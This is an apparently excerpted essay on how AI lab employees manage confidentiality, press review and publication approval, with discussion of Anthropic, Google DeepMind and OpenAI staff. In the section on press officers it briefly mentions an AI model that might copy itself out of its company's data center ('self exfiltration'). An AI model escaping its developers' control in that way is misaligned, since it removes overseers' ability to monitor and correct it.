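A consistent non-answer also leaves false rumours uncorrected. Four in five of the rumours in this example are false, and staff have to let them all stand, though any employee could correct them with one word. That is a good reason to use the non-answer sparingly. Guidance from the US Department of Justice allows an agency to refuse to confirm or deny only when either answer would itself reveal protected information. Even so, the practice has spread. In *Controlling Discourse, Foreclosing Recourse*, Wagner describes state and local agencies adopting a response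 that the federal government had meant for rare national security cases, and warns that this makes oversight difficult. A lab that refuses all questions about unreleased models protects its launch plans with modest harm to the public. If it refused all questions about safety, the public would have little besides its official publications to go on.

Outsiders can also read too much into silence. Hatfield-Dodds told Stein-Perlman that he would be happy for Anthropic to share more on many subjects, and that staff were sometimes just too busy to write things up. The more often staff stay silent for mundane reasons, the less outsiders can infer from any one silence. A critic who treats every unanswered question as an admission assumes that staff would nearly always deny a false charge, but they may rarely bother.

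Even pure opinions can leak information. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky explains in *What is Evidence?* that a rational person's beliefs depend on what they have seen, so if they are also honest, their stated beliefs are evidence for everyone else. An employee who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent in June and 25 percent in August, with no public news in between, has told attentive listeners that something happened at work. Repeating the old figure in August would hide this, but the employee would be misstating their view.

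### True statements that mislead

An employee can mislead people without saying anything false if the fact that would correct their impression is secret. For example, a lab might have published tests showing that its released models stay below the threshold for a dangerous ability, but a week ago an unreleased model crossed it. A journalist asks an employee whether the lab's models have this ability. The employee can truthfully answer, "None of the models we have released has crossed the threshold," and cite the published tests, but most readers will conclude that the lab has no such model.

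If the employee stressed the word "released", experts might guess the secret, and everyone else would still be misled. Adding "I can't discuss unreleased models" would be more honest. But, like any non-answer, it would protect the secret only if the employee had also said it when there was nothing to hide.

Under American law, an agency may answer a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) request for some especially sensitive law-enforcement records as if the records "did not exist", according to a Department of Justice guide. The law treats these records as outside FOIA's requirements, so officials can argue that the answer is technically correct, but the person who asked will usually believe that there are no records. emptywheel's *DOJ Admits It Has Been Lying for 24 Years, Journalists Applaud* (2011) objected to press reports that had confused this practice with the Glomar response, which openly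 withholds an answer. The department had been denying that any records existed. People who discover such a technically correct answer tend to call it a lie, as the headline does. A lab employee who gave one would face the same accusation and would have no statute to justify the answer.

A true statement can also become false because of events the public doesn't know about. Suppose an employee writes in March that the lab has never delayed a model for safety reasons, and the lab then delays one in June without announcing it. Correcting or deleting the post would reveal the delay, but leaving it up would mislead new readers, even though the employee did nothing wrong in writing it.

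Relying on public sources, as Hatfield-Dodds's analogy requires, does not always help either. Suppose an outside analyst estimates that the lab in the chip example used 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An employee of the lab who is writing about trends in computing knows that the true figure is about three times as high. The employee would spread an error by citing the estimate but reveal the secret by correcting it. Leaving the model out would distort the trend and might make readers wonder why. Given these options, the employee may well decide to write about something else.

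### Forgetting where a fact came from

People often remember a fact long after they have forgotten where they learned it. This rarely matters in most jobs, but a lab employee may be allowed to repeat a fact they read in a published paper but not the same fact if they heard it in a meeting.

The introductory AI safety courses that Hatfield-Dodds runs for Anthropic staff clearly separate public from confidential material, so that participants can discuss the public part with friends and family. This separation is manageable for a reading list but much harder for what people pick up over months of meetings, chat messages and lunches.

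Suppose an engineer learns at work that a training technique stops working on very large models. Six months later, a university group publishes a paper showing that the technique fails on small ones. The engineer vaguely remembers the paper and writes on a forum that the technique "is known to fail at any size". The paper supports this only for small models. The engineer knew about the large ones from work, and a competitor who reads the post could save months.

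People struggle even with confidentiality rules that are much simpler than keeping several years of lab work secret. Some meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who else attended. In *On the Chatham House Rule*, researcher Scott Garrabrant admits that he has broken the part about attendance many times, and he found that many people at such events did not know about that part.

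The more factual claims a post contains, the more likely its author is to misremember where at least one came from. With 20 claims and a 98 percent chance of remembering each origin correctly, the chance of at least one mistake is 33 percent. Such a mistake can leak confidential information or lead the author to leave out a fact that was already public. Looking up a public source for every claim catches most mistakes of both kinds. But the cited source may not be why the author believes the claim, and the author's actual evidence may be stronger or support a slightly different conclusion.

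### The case for confidential by default

A lab could let its employees weigh these risks themselves, or it could treat everything as confidential until someone clears it. Hatfield-Dodds endorsed Anthropic's strict rules, writing that the "unilateralist's curse" and "entangled truths" made confidentiality by default "the only viable policy".

The curse comes from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All the members want to do good, but each of them can misjudge whether the step would do good. If it is in fact harmful, it takes only one person who overestimates its value for it to happen. When each person has a probability *p* of making this mistake, and their mistakes are independent, the probability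 that at least one of *n* people makes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In one example, each person has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly approving a harmful step. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent. Nobody in the model is selfish, and each person is as likely to underestimate the step's value as to overestimate it. The group is still biased towards acting because its most optimistic member decides for everyone.

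By the same formula, if 500 employees at a lab could each release a harmful piece of information, and each has a 1 percent chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance of at least one bad release is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. Conjecture, an AI company, used similar arithmetic in its policy on information that is dangerous to spread. If each of 30 people has a 99 percent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 74 percent. With 95 percent reliability it falls to 21 percent, and with 90 percent to 4 percent. Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company will get out. This is mainly a reason to tell fewer people, which a lab can do without forbidding staff to discuss everything else.

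The 99 percent figure is based on 500 employees judging independently, but colleagues read the same guidance and copy each other's sense of what is sensitive. If they worked in 25 teams, and everyone in a team made the same judgement, the probability of a bad release would fall to 22 percent. If the whole company judged alike, it would be 1 percent, but then everyone would make the mistake together and nobody would object. Most employees also don't know any given secret or never write in public. If only 20 people both know the secret and write in public, and they judge independently, the probability is 18 percent.

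But a lab has more than one secret. If each of those 20 people knows 25 secrets that they might wrongly think safe to release, there are again 500 chances for error, and the probability of at least one bad release is again 99 percent if the errors are independent. The calculation exaggerates the danger to any one secret, but a lab that left every decision to individual judgement should still expect some of its secrets to leak.

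Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to counter the unilateralist's curse. Members of the group can share their reasoning, though this fails when sharing the information is the danger. They can demand stronger evidence before acting alone, and the more people who could act, the stronger it should be. Or they can defer to the group or an existing institution even when they disagree, a rule the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Confidentiality by default follows this last approach, since an employee who believes that publishing something would do good still leaves the choice to the company.

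Hatfield-Dodds's other idea comes from *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, where Yudkowsky (2008) argued that facts are connected in more ways than anyone can foresee. For example, someone who lies about where a pebble came from doesn't know what a geologist could tell from its shape. His point about lies also applies to secrets, because an employee can't predict what an expert will infer from an innocent remark. The podcast guest who mentioned 90 days had this problem.

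Yudkowsky also wrote that "some entanglements are much stronger than others", and several commenters thought that he had still overestimated them. In *Dark Side Epistemology*, he reports that a geologist told him most driveway pebbles come from beaches anyway, so an expert could not catch the lie in his pebble example. The strength of the connection matters for labs too. The length of a training run is closely connected to the computing power behind it, but an employee's view that safety tests should take longer reveals hardly any technical secrets. Yudkowsky's argument therefore gives labs good reason to be strict about technical facts, and much less reason to be strict about opinions on policy.

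### What the rule also hides

Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, agreed that Hatfield-Dodds was in a stressful position but blamed Anthropic's leaders for putting him there. He argued that a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets would tell staff what they could not discuss. On most safety questions, Anthropic instead seemed to permit only a list of approved subjects, most of them already public. When Pace raised problems with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous AI capabilities, staff told him they wanted to say more about how it might improve or change but were not allowed to. He suspected the leaders had made the confidentiality rules so strict partly to keep people like Hatfield-Dodds out of public arguments.

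Pace's evidence was his own account of private conversations, and he was guessing at the motive. Hatfield-Dodds replied that he was confident everyone involved in setting the rules saw the added difficulty of public communication as a drawback, not a benefit. He was in a better position than Pace to know, but he worked for the people he was defending, and confidentiality prevented him from showing outsiders why he was confident.

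Pace answered that even if the default was necessary, it gave Anthropic a duty to work harder at explaining itself. Because individual employees could not speak freely, he said, the company should have teams whose job was to find out what it could publish and to answer critics directly in comment sections and interviews. He thought some research teams should spend 10 to 50 percent of their year preparing their research and decision-making principles for publication. He argued that companies that impose a grave risk on people who never agreed to it owe those people answers. Another commenter wanted to hear from staff because Anthropic's policy left its response to a worrying test result largely to the company's discretion, so outsiders could not tell from the written rules what would happen.

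These positions are more compatible than the argument's tone suggested. A confidential-by-default rule determines who may release information, and Hatfield-Dodds gave good reasons for not leaving that decision to each employee. Pace's main complaint was about how much the company releases, which the rule does not determine. Hatfield-Dodds had partly addressed this in his reply to Stein-Perlman, where he wrote that Anthropic had generally thought about each request to do more and concluded that it had already found the best available trade-off. He also wrote that communicating more would burden people who were already overloaded. A shortage of time is a believable explanation, but a company can fix that shortage by hiring.

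The unilateralist's curse also gives a company less support than Hatfield-Dodds implied. In the model, a release is harmful if it damages the common good. An employer will also consider embarrassment and lost revenue, so leaving the decision to the employer helps the public only when their interests coincide. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that existing institutions can be biased, and they consider giving a say to everyone the decision would affect. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them, but many outsiders might have voted in favour.

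Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history does not clearly support their principle, because much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who defied the majority. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply posted on LessWrong, emphasizes their admission. Neither side has counted the cases, and for a lab, whether defying the majority does more good than harm probably depends on the kind of secret. A single mistaken release of instructions for a weapon could be disastrous and impossible to undo, while mistakenly releasing an argument over safety policy would mostly embarrass the company and make colleagues less candid.

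Strict rules can even weaken the protection of the most dangerous secrets. In an older LessWrong discussion about a research institute that kept its research secret by default, a commenter with long experience of secrecy warned that having too many secrets makes the few that matter less safe. The commenter also expected the policy to slow the exchange of ideas among the institute's allies more than among its adversaries. Labs have far more resources than that institute had and can enforce their rules better, but their safety researchers also depend on colleagues elsewhere to find mistakes in their work.

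Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. When any member of a group can block a step, the most pessimistic member decides for everyone. If a harmless and useful statement needs approval from five people, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly blocking it, about 41 percent of such statements will never appear. When a lab adds another approver to prevent leaks, it also loses more of these statements, and outsiders can't tell what they are missing.

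## How a statement is reviewed before it appears

The number of people who check a statement depends mostly on where it will appear. An employee can often post on X without asking anyone, but a research paper about the company's own models may need several approvals. No frontier lab seems to have published its full review procedure, so outsiders rely on staff comments, resignation notes and leaks. The table below lists the steps, though few statements go through all of them. It combines those accounts with some guesswork about the least documented steps.

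| Step | What the reviewer mainly looks for | Power to stop the statement | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's own check | Secrets and errors | Complete | The author leaves things out |
| Colleagues | Errors, and secrets the author missed | None, formally | Redrafting |
| Communications staff | Bad press | Can refuse permission for interviews and podcasts | Softer wording, cuts or no interview |
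| Lawyers and security staff | Legal trouble, and details that help attackers or rivals | Probably strong | Deleted passages |
| Publication review | All of the above, plus commercial value | Can block or delay a paper | Delays of up to six months at Google DeepMind |

### The author and colleagues

Authors know better than anyone whether a draft reflects what they think, but they can only guess what the company will later call sensitive. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) cites a letter in which the dismissed researchers say that one of them, Mikita Balesni, took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. OpenAI still concluded that all three had mishandled information "outside established company procedures", according to a statement quoted by The Straits Times. The statement did not describe those procedures,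 so outsiders cannot tell whether Balesni misjudged a detail, skipped an approval or did neither. Although he was sharing documents with specialists rather than publishing them, someone drafting a blog post also has to guess what the company will consider sensitive.

Colleagues can catch some of what an author misses, such as a harmless-looking number that would let a reader calculate something confidential. They usually have no formal power to stop a post, but Zac Hatfield-Dodds redrafted his LessWrong comment about confidentiality after showing it to colleagues at Anthropic. Reviewing one comment is a small favour to ask, but checking every claim in a long essay could take a colleague most of a day.

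### Why a press officer may cut a true sentence

Communications staff protect the company's reputation. This overlaps with protecting its secrets, since leaks make bad headlines, but the two jobs are different. Suppose an employee wants to say on a podcast, "I think there's a 10 percent chance this technology kills everyone, and I wish all the companies would stop." A colleague checking for leaks and errors would have no reason to object, because the sentence contains no secrets and accurately describes what the employee believes. But a communications reviewer may consider it the worst sentence in the interview, because a journalist could put it in a headline next to the company's name.

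A reviewer who leaves in a sentence that causes a scandal has failed, but nobody outside the company complains when a sentence is cut, because listeners never learn what they missed. Even a 2 percent chance of a scandal is then reason enough to cut, however much the sentence might benefit the public, because the employer did not ask the reviewer to weigh that benefit. Accuracy is little help to the employee and can even make the sentence more awkward, since the company cannot respond to a true statement by correcting it.

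Rewording can do similar damage without making anything false. To describe the possibility that an AI model might copy itself out of the company's computers, an employee can say that it might "escape the data center" or use the term "self exfiltration". Specialists understand both, but the second probably won't alarm a general audience, and a journalist will struggle to write a headline with it.

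### Media permission as a repeated game

Both phrases come from Neel Nanda, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind and had recently appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in an episode that Wiblin wrote up. Nanda was arguing in the comments under the 2025 LessWrong post *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, in which Bagiński and Buteau urged lab employees who would prefer a ban on building artificial general intelligence to say so publicly.

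Nanda disagreed. He did not think a ban was politically achievable, and he expected a public call for one to either go unnoticed or annoy the people inside the lab he hoped to influence. His main opponent in the thread, who had written a book arguing for a global ban, wanted researchers to mention their alarm whenever they appeared on podcasts. Otherwise, the opponent wrote, they would leave "a false impression that the scientists have things under control".

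Nanda agreed that media appearances were a real problem but said that only a small fraction of lab safety staff make them. He guessed that large companies let employees go on podcasts or speak to journalists on the record only if they trust them not to say things that lead to hostile articles. Employees may hold alarming opinions as long as they do not express them in that role. He called this arrangement a "repeated game", a game theory term for repeated dealings in which how each party behaves now affects how the others treat them later. An employee who causes a mess in one interview stops getting permission for others.

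Nanda added that it is hard to cause a mess even once on a podcast, because "company comms departments often require edit rights to the podcast". Podcast producers also have a reason to cooperate, since they want to interview other employees of the same lab. Edit rights let the employer remove an answer after the recording, and the audience will still hear what sounds like a spontaneous conversation. Nanda did not say whether anyone at Google had edited his own interview.

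He described his approach to interviews that are not purely technical as saying only true things, taking care with the more provocative ones, and avoiding subjects on which he cannot say anything worthwhile. He thought people should always assume that a representative of a large company is not fully speaking their mind. He felt "kinda sad" that someone who did not assume this might draw wrong conclusions from his podcast appearance. He considered this a real drawback, but one worth accepting.

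His opponent thought the harm was much greater. Labs justify their riskiest work partly by pointing to the researchers they employ to make it safe, so those researchers' apparent approval helps the work continue. The opponent called this "alignmentwashing", comparing it to companies advertising token environmental projects. The opponent would be satisfied with a friendly aside at the beginning or end of a two-hour podcast, saying that the situation was insane and the world would do better to stop, and was not asking researchers to spend the whole podcast attacking the industry. If a company would punish even that, the opponent thought a researcher who held that view should consider resigning and publicly giving the restriction as the reason. The opponent expected such a resignation to make news, as Daniel Kokotajlo's had, and noted that Evan Hubinger could apparently say such things at Anthropic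 and keep his job.

Nanda replied that the aside would not get anyone fired. The company would probably stop approving that person's interviews, perhaps after a warning, and only someone who then kept giving interviews against instructions would risk dismissal. He saw a large difference between this and firing people for their beliefs. He also argued that large companies are bureaucracies whose parts often have conflicting aims. The staff who handle media requests are there to promote the company's image and minimise risk to it, and nobody expects them to decide whether a safety issue matters enough to the world to justify bad press. Senior managers could decide that, but they are extremely busy, and an employee needs a good reason to involve them. Nanda therefore inferred little from a timid media policy about whether he could persuade other parts of Google to use safer techniques, which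 he considered a much larger part of his work than interviews.

His opponent agreed that companies are incoherent in this way and saw an opportunity in it. A researcher who received a warning could challenge it and explain why AI risk differs from an employee's unrelated political opinions. Senior people would then have to choose a policy, and he expected them to pay attention if many safety researchers were seriously considering leaving over the issue.

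Nanda plausibly explains how a company can filter its researchers' opinions without anyone intending to deceive the public. But his explanation does not answer the objection about false reassurance. A reviewer worried about headlines will remove alarming remarks far more often than reassuring ones, so listeners hear the calmer part of what a worried researcher thinks. Nanda's advice to discount what company representatives say can correct for some of this, but listeners cannot know how much to discount. His account consists of informed guesses about large companies, hedged with "I'd guess" and "probably", and should not be read as Google's written policy.

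Later events fit one of those guesses, that a provocative post on X causes less trouble than an unauthorised interview. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in 2026 Andreas Kirsch publicly dismissed the restrictions in Google's contract with the Pentagon as "meaningless weasel words" and wrote that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to be associated with the lab. Kirsch had signed a non-disparagement clause, but he stayed at Google DeepMind until he resigned that October. At OpenAI, Balesni posted in September that he worked there and put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10 percent. The next day, his colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. A press officer probably would not have approved any of these posts.

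### Conversations that employers refused

At the end of 2022, the AI company Conjecture tried to organise public discussions about how dangerous advanced AI would be. It invited people from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, staff of several charitable funders and research institutes, and some independent researchers. To make participation safe, the organisers let participants edit the transcript of their own conversation and veto its publication, and promised to moderate comments strictly.

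Most of the people Conjecture contacted were very interested, but many checked with their employers and reported that they would not get approval to share their positions publicly. One OpenAI researcher took part, but OpenAI afterwards "strongly recommended" not publishing the conversation, and it never appeared. When Conjecture announced that it was pausing the project, only two conversations were ready to publish, one with Paul Christiano and one with John Wentworth. Another, with someone at DeepMind, was still waiting for approval.

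Participants had a veto over the transcript, so they could have removed any secret that slipped out or withdrawn altogether. An employer that still refused was probably worried about something other than leaks, or did not trust its employee to notice them. One reader of the announcement suspected that nervous HR or legal staff were responsible. Employers may also have refused because someone would have had to check each transcript, and Conjecture admitted that it lacked the standing in the field to make the project a priority for others. Conjecture gave only its own side, and did not say how many refusals it received or name most of the organisations that refused, so some may have been funders or non-profits rather than labs.

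### A deal struck in advance

Joe Carlsmith had written publicly about AI risk for years at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, when he announced in 2025 that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he said that losing his freedom to write had been a key concern, and that he had spent some time settling the rules with the company beforehand.

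Under their agreement, he needs Anthropic's sign-off for public writing specifically about his work there. He may write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself and that the communications staff have not approved what he says. He also planned to keep those staff informally updated on his writing about AI. The communications staff of both employers received the announcement before he published it.

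Carlsmith wrote that he was "less sure than I'd like to be that Anthropic is net good" for the world, though on balance he thought it was. He did not endorse all of the company's past behaviour, believed he worried substantially more than its typical employee about AI systems pursuing aims of their own, and thought he might have pushed harder for regulation. He did not say whether the communications staff had asked for changes, but either they raised no objection to these passages or he was free to ignore one.

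The agreement gives Anthropic control over the subject Carlsmith would know most about but leaves his general opinions alone. He still expected some friction, because social pressure can influence what people write even when no rule does, he would learn things that were truly confidential, and he would be busy. If he could no longer do roughly the writing he wanted, he would treat this as a strong reason to leave. However, he described the arrangement before his first day, when he had no company secrets to protect and no dispute had tested the rules. He also had a reputation to bargain with, so a junior engineer who asked for the same terms might not get them.

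### Lawyers and security staff

Public accounts of what employees may say mention legal and security review much less often than communications review, but the purposes of legal and security review are easier to infer. A security reviewer looks for details that would help someone break into the company or misuse a model. A lawyer looks for customer data, legal advice the company wants to keep privileged, and breaches of contracts with partners. Since Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, its lawyers have also had to consider whether a remark could mislead investors.

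These reviewers can often point to a passage and give a reason for removing it, as Anthropic did when it labelled the five cuts in its sabotage report. An author can then dispute the label or try a different wording. But a lawyer may object to an accurate sentence that reveals nothing secret. If an employee writes that the company should have noticed a published flaw months earlier, someone suing the company could quote the sentence in court. An apology can be risky for the same reason, and a cautious lawyer will prefer a statement that concedes as little as possible.

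### Publication review at Google DeepMind

Research papers go through the most formal review, and the most detailed account of it concerns Google DeepMind. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the Financial Times cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists in an April 2025 report that the lab had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Authors now had to convince several staff members before they could publish, and papers on generative AI that the lab considered strategic faced a six-month embargo.

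Only some of the reported reasons concerned secrets. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, which also relays the Financial Times story, says the lab blocked papers that contained sensitive information about its Gemini models, as well as comparisons with competitors that made Gemini look bad. A comparison of two products on public sale need not reveal any secret, since a university group could buy access to both and run the same tests. The lab also held back some papers about weaknesses in other companies' AI systems to avoid seeming hostile. Safety can be a good reason to hold back such a paper until the other company has fixed the problem, but a wish to seem friendly would justify withholding it even after that.

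Delay matters even when a paper is eventually published. Google released Gemini 2.5 in March 2025. If researchers had spent two months testing it for weaknesses and then waited out a six-month embargo, their paper would have appeared in late November, around the time Gemini 3 replaced it. Readers could still have learned something from the method, but they would have found out about the product's weaknesses after most of its useful life was over.

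DeepMind said it still shared a lot of research and acknowledged that its policy had changed. One scientist told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer for a researcher", and it was the direct reason some people left. Fortune (2026) described the same rules in August and cited Zeki's data on departures from the lab. Of the people who had left in the previous year, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers suggested that the tighter rules might have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions.

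The timing fits but is weak evidence that the rules drove many of these people away. The DeepMind employees who spoke to Nolan that month attributed departures to aggressive recruiting by rivals, frustration at falling behind and the hope of getting rich from shares in companies about to go public. Researchers who moved to OpenAI also did not obviously gain more freedom to publish.

No public report seems to describe a change to DeepMind's publication rules in 2026. That August, Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, reporting directly to the head of Google. Several engineers feared that DeepMind would lose independence. A Google spokesperson said it would keep its research autonomy but did not say what that meant for papers.

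### Publication review at Anthropic and OpenAI

The little that outsiders know about Anthropic's publication review comes from its own researchers and is mostly favourable. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post whose author questioned current and former lab employees, cites two of them. One said in late 2023 that the company had a policy of publishing safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. The other said more recently that researchers were "generally very free to publish things" but that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it up. Both are unnamed, and neither said who makes the final decision.

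The same post collects more mixed accounts from OpenAI. Leo Gao, a researcher there, wrote that the company publishes most of its research on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). He added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure and that colleagues could have a different experience. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish work that drew attention to such risks. Another former employee said that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, had mostly been free to publish, but OpenAI has since disbanded it. Calvin French-Owen, also a former employee, wrote that most of OpenAI's safety work goes unpublished. He and Gao could both be right, because French-Owen was describing all of the company's safety work, much of which concerns practical matters such as hate speech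 and fraud-like attacks on chatbots.

A former policy researcher at OpenAI told the post's author that getting approval had become harder over several years, and that policy papers had a much better chance if they offered a solution to the problem they described. This preference is understandable, since the company will have to answer questions about the problem. But outsiders most need to hear about unsolved problems, because they might help solve them or decide that the company should wait. The post's author also worries, while calling this speculation, that a lab might hide a safety technique that works but costs too much to use, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the lab's own products lack it.

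According to the post, most safety research probably went unpublished for more ordinary reasons, such as lack of time or results too minor for a paper. Labs may still hold back some research to protect their reputations, and two departures from OpenAI made that complaint public.

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence. Explaining his departure in October 2024, he said that he now found it hard to publish on every subject he considered important. He did not accuse OpenAI of suppressing a particular result. He expected to have more freedom and time outside the company to work on questions that affected the whole industry. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding his team. It also recalled that chief executive Sam Altman had berated Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for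 co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

Economists who had worked under Brundage began working under OpenAI's new chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. Less than a year later, in September 2025, Tom Cunningham left the economic research team. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which relays a WIRED investigation. At least one other team member had also left. Anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings about economic harm, such as lost jobs, and preferred good news, such as a report that its products saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

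OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji and that the team's rigorous work covered disruptions as well as benefits. But a growing team can still hold back unwelcome results. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, responded more directly in an internal message after Cunningham left. He wrote that he did not think OpenAI should avoid hard subjects, but that it was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world", and that people expected it to take responsibility for outcomes.

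Kwon's position could mean that OpenAI should present a worrying result together with a plan to deal with it. It could also justify withholding the result until a plan exists, which is what the former policy researcher described. Neither Cunningham's message nor the anonymous accounts, as eWeek relays them, identify a finished study that OpenAI blocked, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how often this happened.

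Selective approval can mislead readers even when every published paper is accurate. Suppose a company's economists complete 20 sound studies of AI and jobs, of which ten find benefits and ten find harm. If reviewers approve nine of the favourable studies and three of the unfavourable ones, 75 percent of the published papers will report benefits. Readers could not detect this imbalance by checking the papers for errors. They would need to know how many studies the company had held back and what those studies found.

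## How audiences read staff statements, and how statements go wrong

Readers decide what a public statement means, and they read it for different reasons. Some want to learn something, some want the company to behave differently, and some are looking for a damaging quotation. A lab employee who posts a few sentences on a forum has to write for all of them.

### One employee's list of costs

Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and often criticises the labs. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, a running thread of short posts on LessWrong, he argued that more discussion of AI should move from X to LessWrong, despite LessWrong's faults. An Anthropic employee, speaking only for himself, replied with a list of things that make him take part less. Other commenters addressed him as "Sam" and "Marks", so he is almost certainly Samuel Marks, the safety team leader who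 publicly backed parts of Jacob Coxon's warning.

Marks considered lack of time the most important factor. He wrote that a public forum makes this slightly worse because colleagues waiting for something from him can see that he is commenting on LessWrong instead.

He also disliked how discussions turned into advocacy. He usually joined a thread to discuss a technical or factual point, but people sometimes stopped caring whether the point was correct, assumed that it was, and pressed Anthropic through him to act on it. This frustrated him most when they attributed a house view to him that he did not hold or was unsure about. He wished people would treat him as a normal person rather than "one of Anthropic's many faces", though he accepted that they might reasonably treat AI company staff a little differently.

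Some commenters were also needlessly rude. Marks thought people who believe AI companies are doing harm may legitimately shame their employees, but he wanted them to keep the shaming separate from scientific discussion. He was not asking for gentler criticism. He praised Greenblatt's posts about Anthropic as critical without being rude, and disagreed with Greenblatt's suggestion that people who find a problem in a paper should normally email its authors before posting.

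Marks wished he could write what he believed and let confused readers ask him to clarify. But he had found that some people infer from his tone how optimistic Anthropic is, while others may search his posts for the sentence that sounds worst. His nightmare was that he would write that Anthropic should do something, readers would take this as a soft commitment, and they would feel he had misled them if the company did something else. Confidentiality came last on his list, and he found it hardest on questions about what Anthropic should or will do.

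An OpenAI employee in the same discussion was more positive about LessWrong. People had attacked him much less there than on X, and he admired the forum for welcoming lab staff at all, since he could not imagine a vegan forum letting meat company employees post. But he warned that rudeness could only make him stop reading and posting, and would not make him leave OpenAI or change his work.

One commenter objected to the idea that people should impose social penalties on lab staff somewhere else. The commenter argued that discussions on LessWrong influence decisions at many organisations, and that people will inevitably gain or lose standing there because of what they do off the site. Calls for a calmer tone can also hide a real conflict. This is a fair objection to banning the subject, but Marks had asked only that people keep it out of technical threads.

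Critics may also bring complaints to staff because they have no other place to raise them. Another reply to Marks argued that complaints about Anthropic will come up in every conversation its staff join as long as the company's leaders do not reliably answer their critics in public.

### Writing for a hostile reader

Marks said he has to write "somewhat defensively", by anticipating honest misunderstandings and rewording anything a malicious reader could twist. He ended one comment with a list of things he did not believe.

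Suppose an employee wants to write, "I think we should test models for longer before release." A journalist could quote this as an admission that the company's tests are too short. A campaigner could treat it as a promise of longer tests, and a competitor might wonder whether the next model has done something alarming. So the employee changes it to, "Speaking only for myself, I think every AI company, including mine, should test models for longer before release. I don't have an unreleased model in mind, and I'm not predicting what Anthropic will do."

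The statement has grown from 10 words to 34. The disclaimer about unreleased models also has the same weakness as an inconsistent "no comment", because regular readers may notice when it is missing. Never including it is safer, but then the competitor can keep speculating about unreleased models.

The drawbacks on Marks's list make each other worse. A comment might take ten minutes to write, another twenty to make safe, and a colleague half an hour to check. If it attracts two replies that need equally careful answers, the two employees will have spent three hours between them. An employee who also expects insults will often decide not to comment. As more staff make this decision, the few who still post have to answer for the whole company, and readers see fewer examples of disagreement within it, which makes it easier to assume that the company has a single view.

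Caution can also cause the distrust it is meant to prevent. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised two remarks in a Wired article about Anthropic's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said she was "not the expert" on effective altruism and that the term seemed a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that it was "not a theme of the organization". The post listed many easily checked connections, including early investors, senior staff and Amodei's husband, who co-founded one of the movement's best-known funders. Its author wrote that they trusted the company less on large matters because it was evasive about small ones like this.

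An Anthropic employee replied that the quotations were misleading in isolation, and that it is very hard to look good when a journalist searches everything you have said for the most damning line. But the employee also wanted the company to be less evasive about its connection to the movement. No confidentiality rule prevented a plain answer. The post suggested saying that many people at Anthropic are motivated by the movement's principles, which would have given critics little to criticize.

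Readers also notice what a speaker leaves out. One LessWrong commenter recalled that Senator Cory Booker had asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, an open-ended question about AI policy. Clark answered that his top priority was getting the government to use AI successfully, and he did not mention the risk of losing control of AI. The commenter concluded that Clark either did not care much about that risk or was not being very honest with policymakers. Another possible explanation is that Clark chose the subject he thought a senator could act on. In other remarks quoted in the thread, he called for tests to keep dangerous technology off the market. The commenter held Clark to a higher standard than ordinary employees because communicating with policymakers was his job.

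Marks considered it invalid to infer Anthropic's optimism from the tone of his writing, and he is probably right about a single researcher. It is more reasonable to infer a company's outlook from its chief executive's essay. Greenblatt agreed with the main message of Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, that AI poses massive risks which humanity may handle badly. But he thought the essay also strongly implied that Anthropic "has this covered" and could build powerful AI without unreasonable risk if it had a small lead over its competitors. Greenblatt did not believe this.

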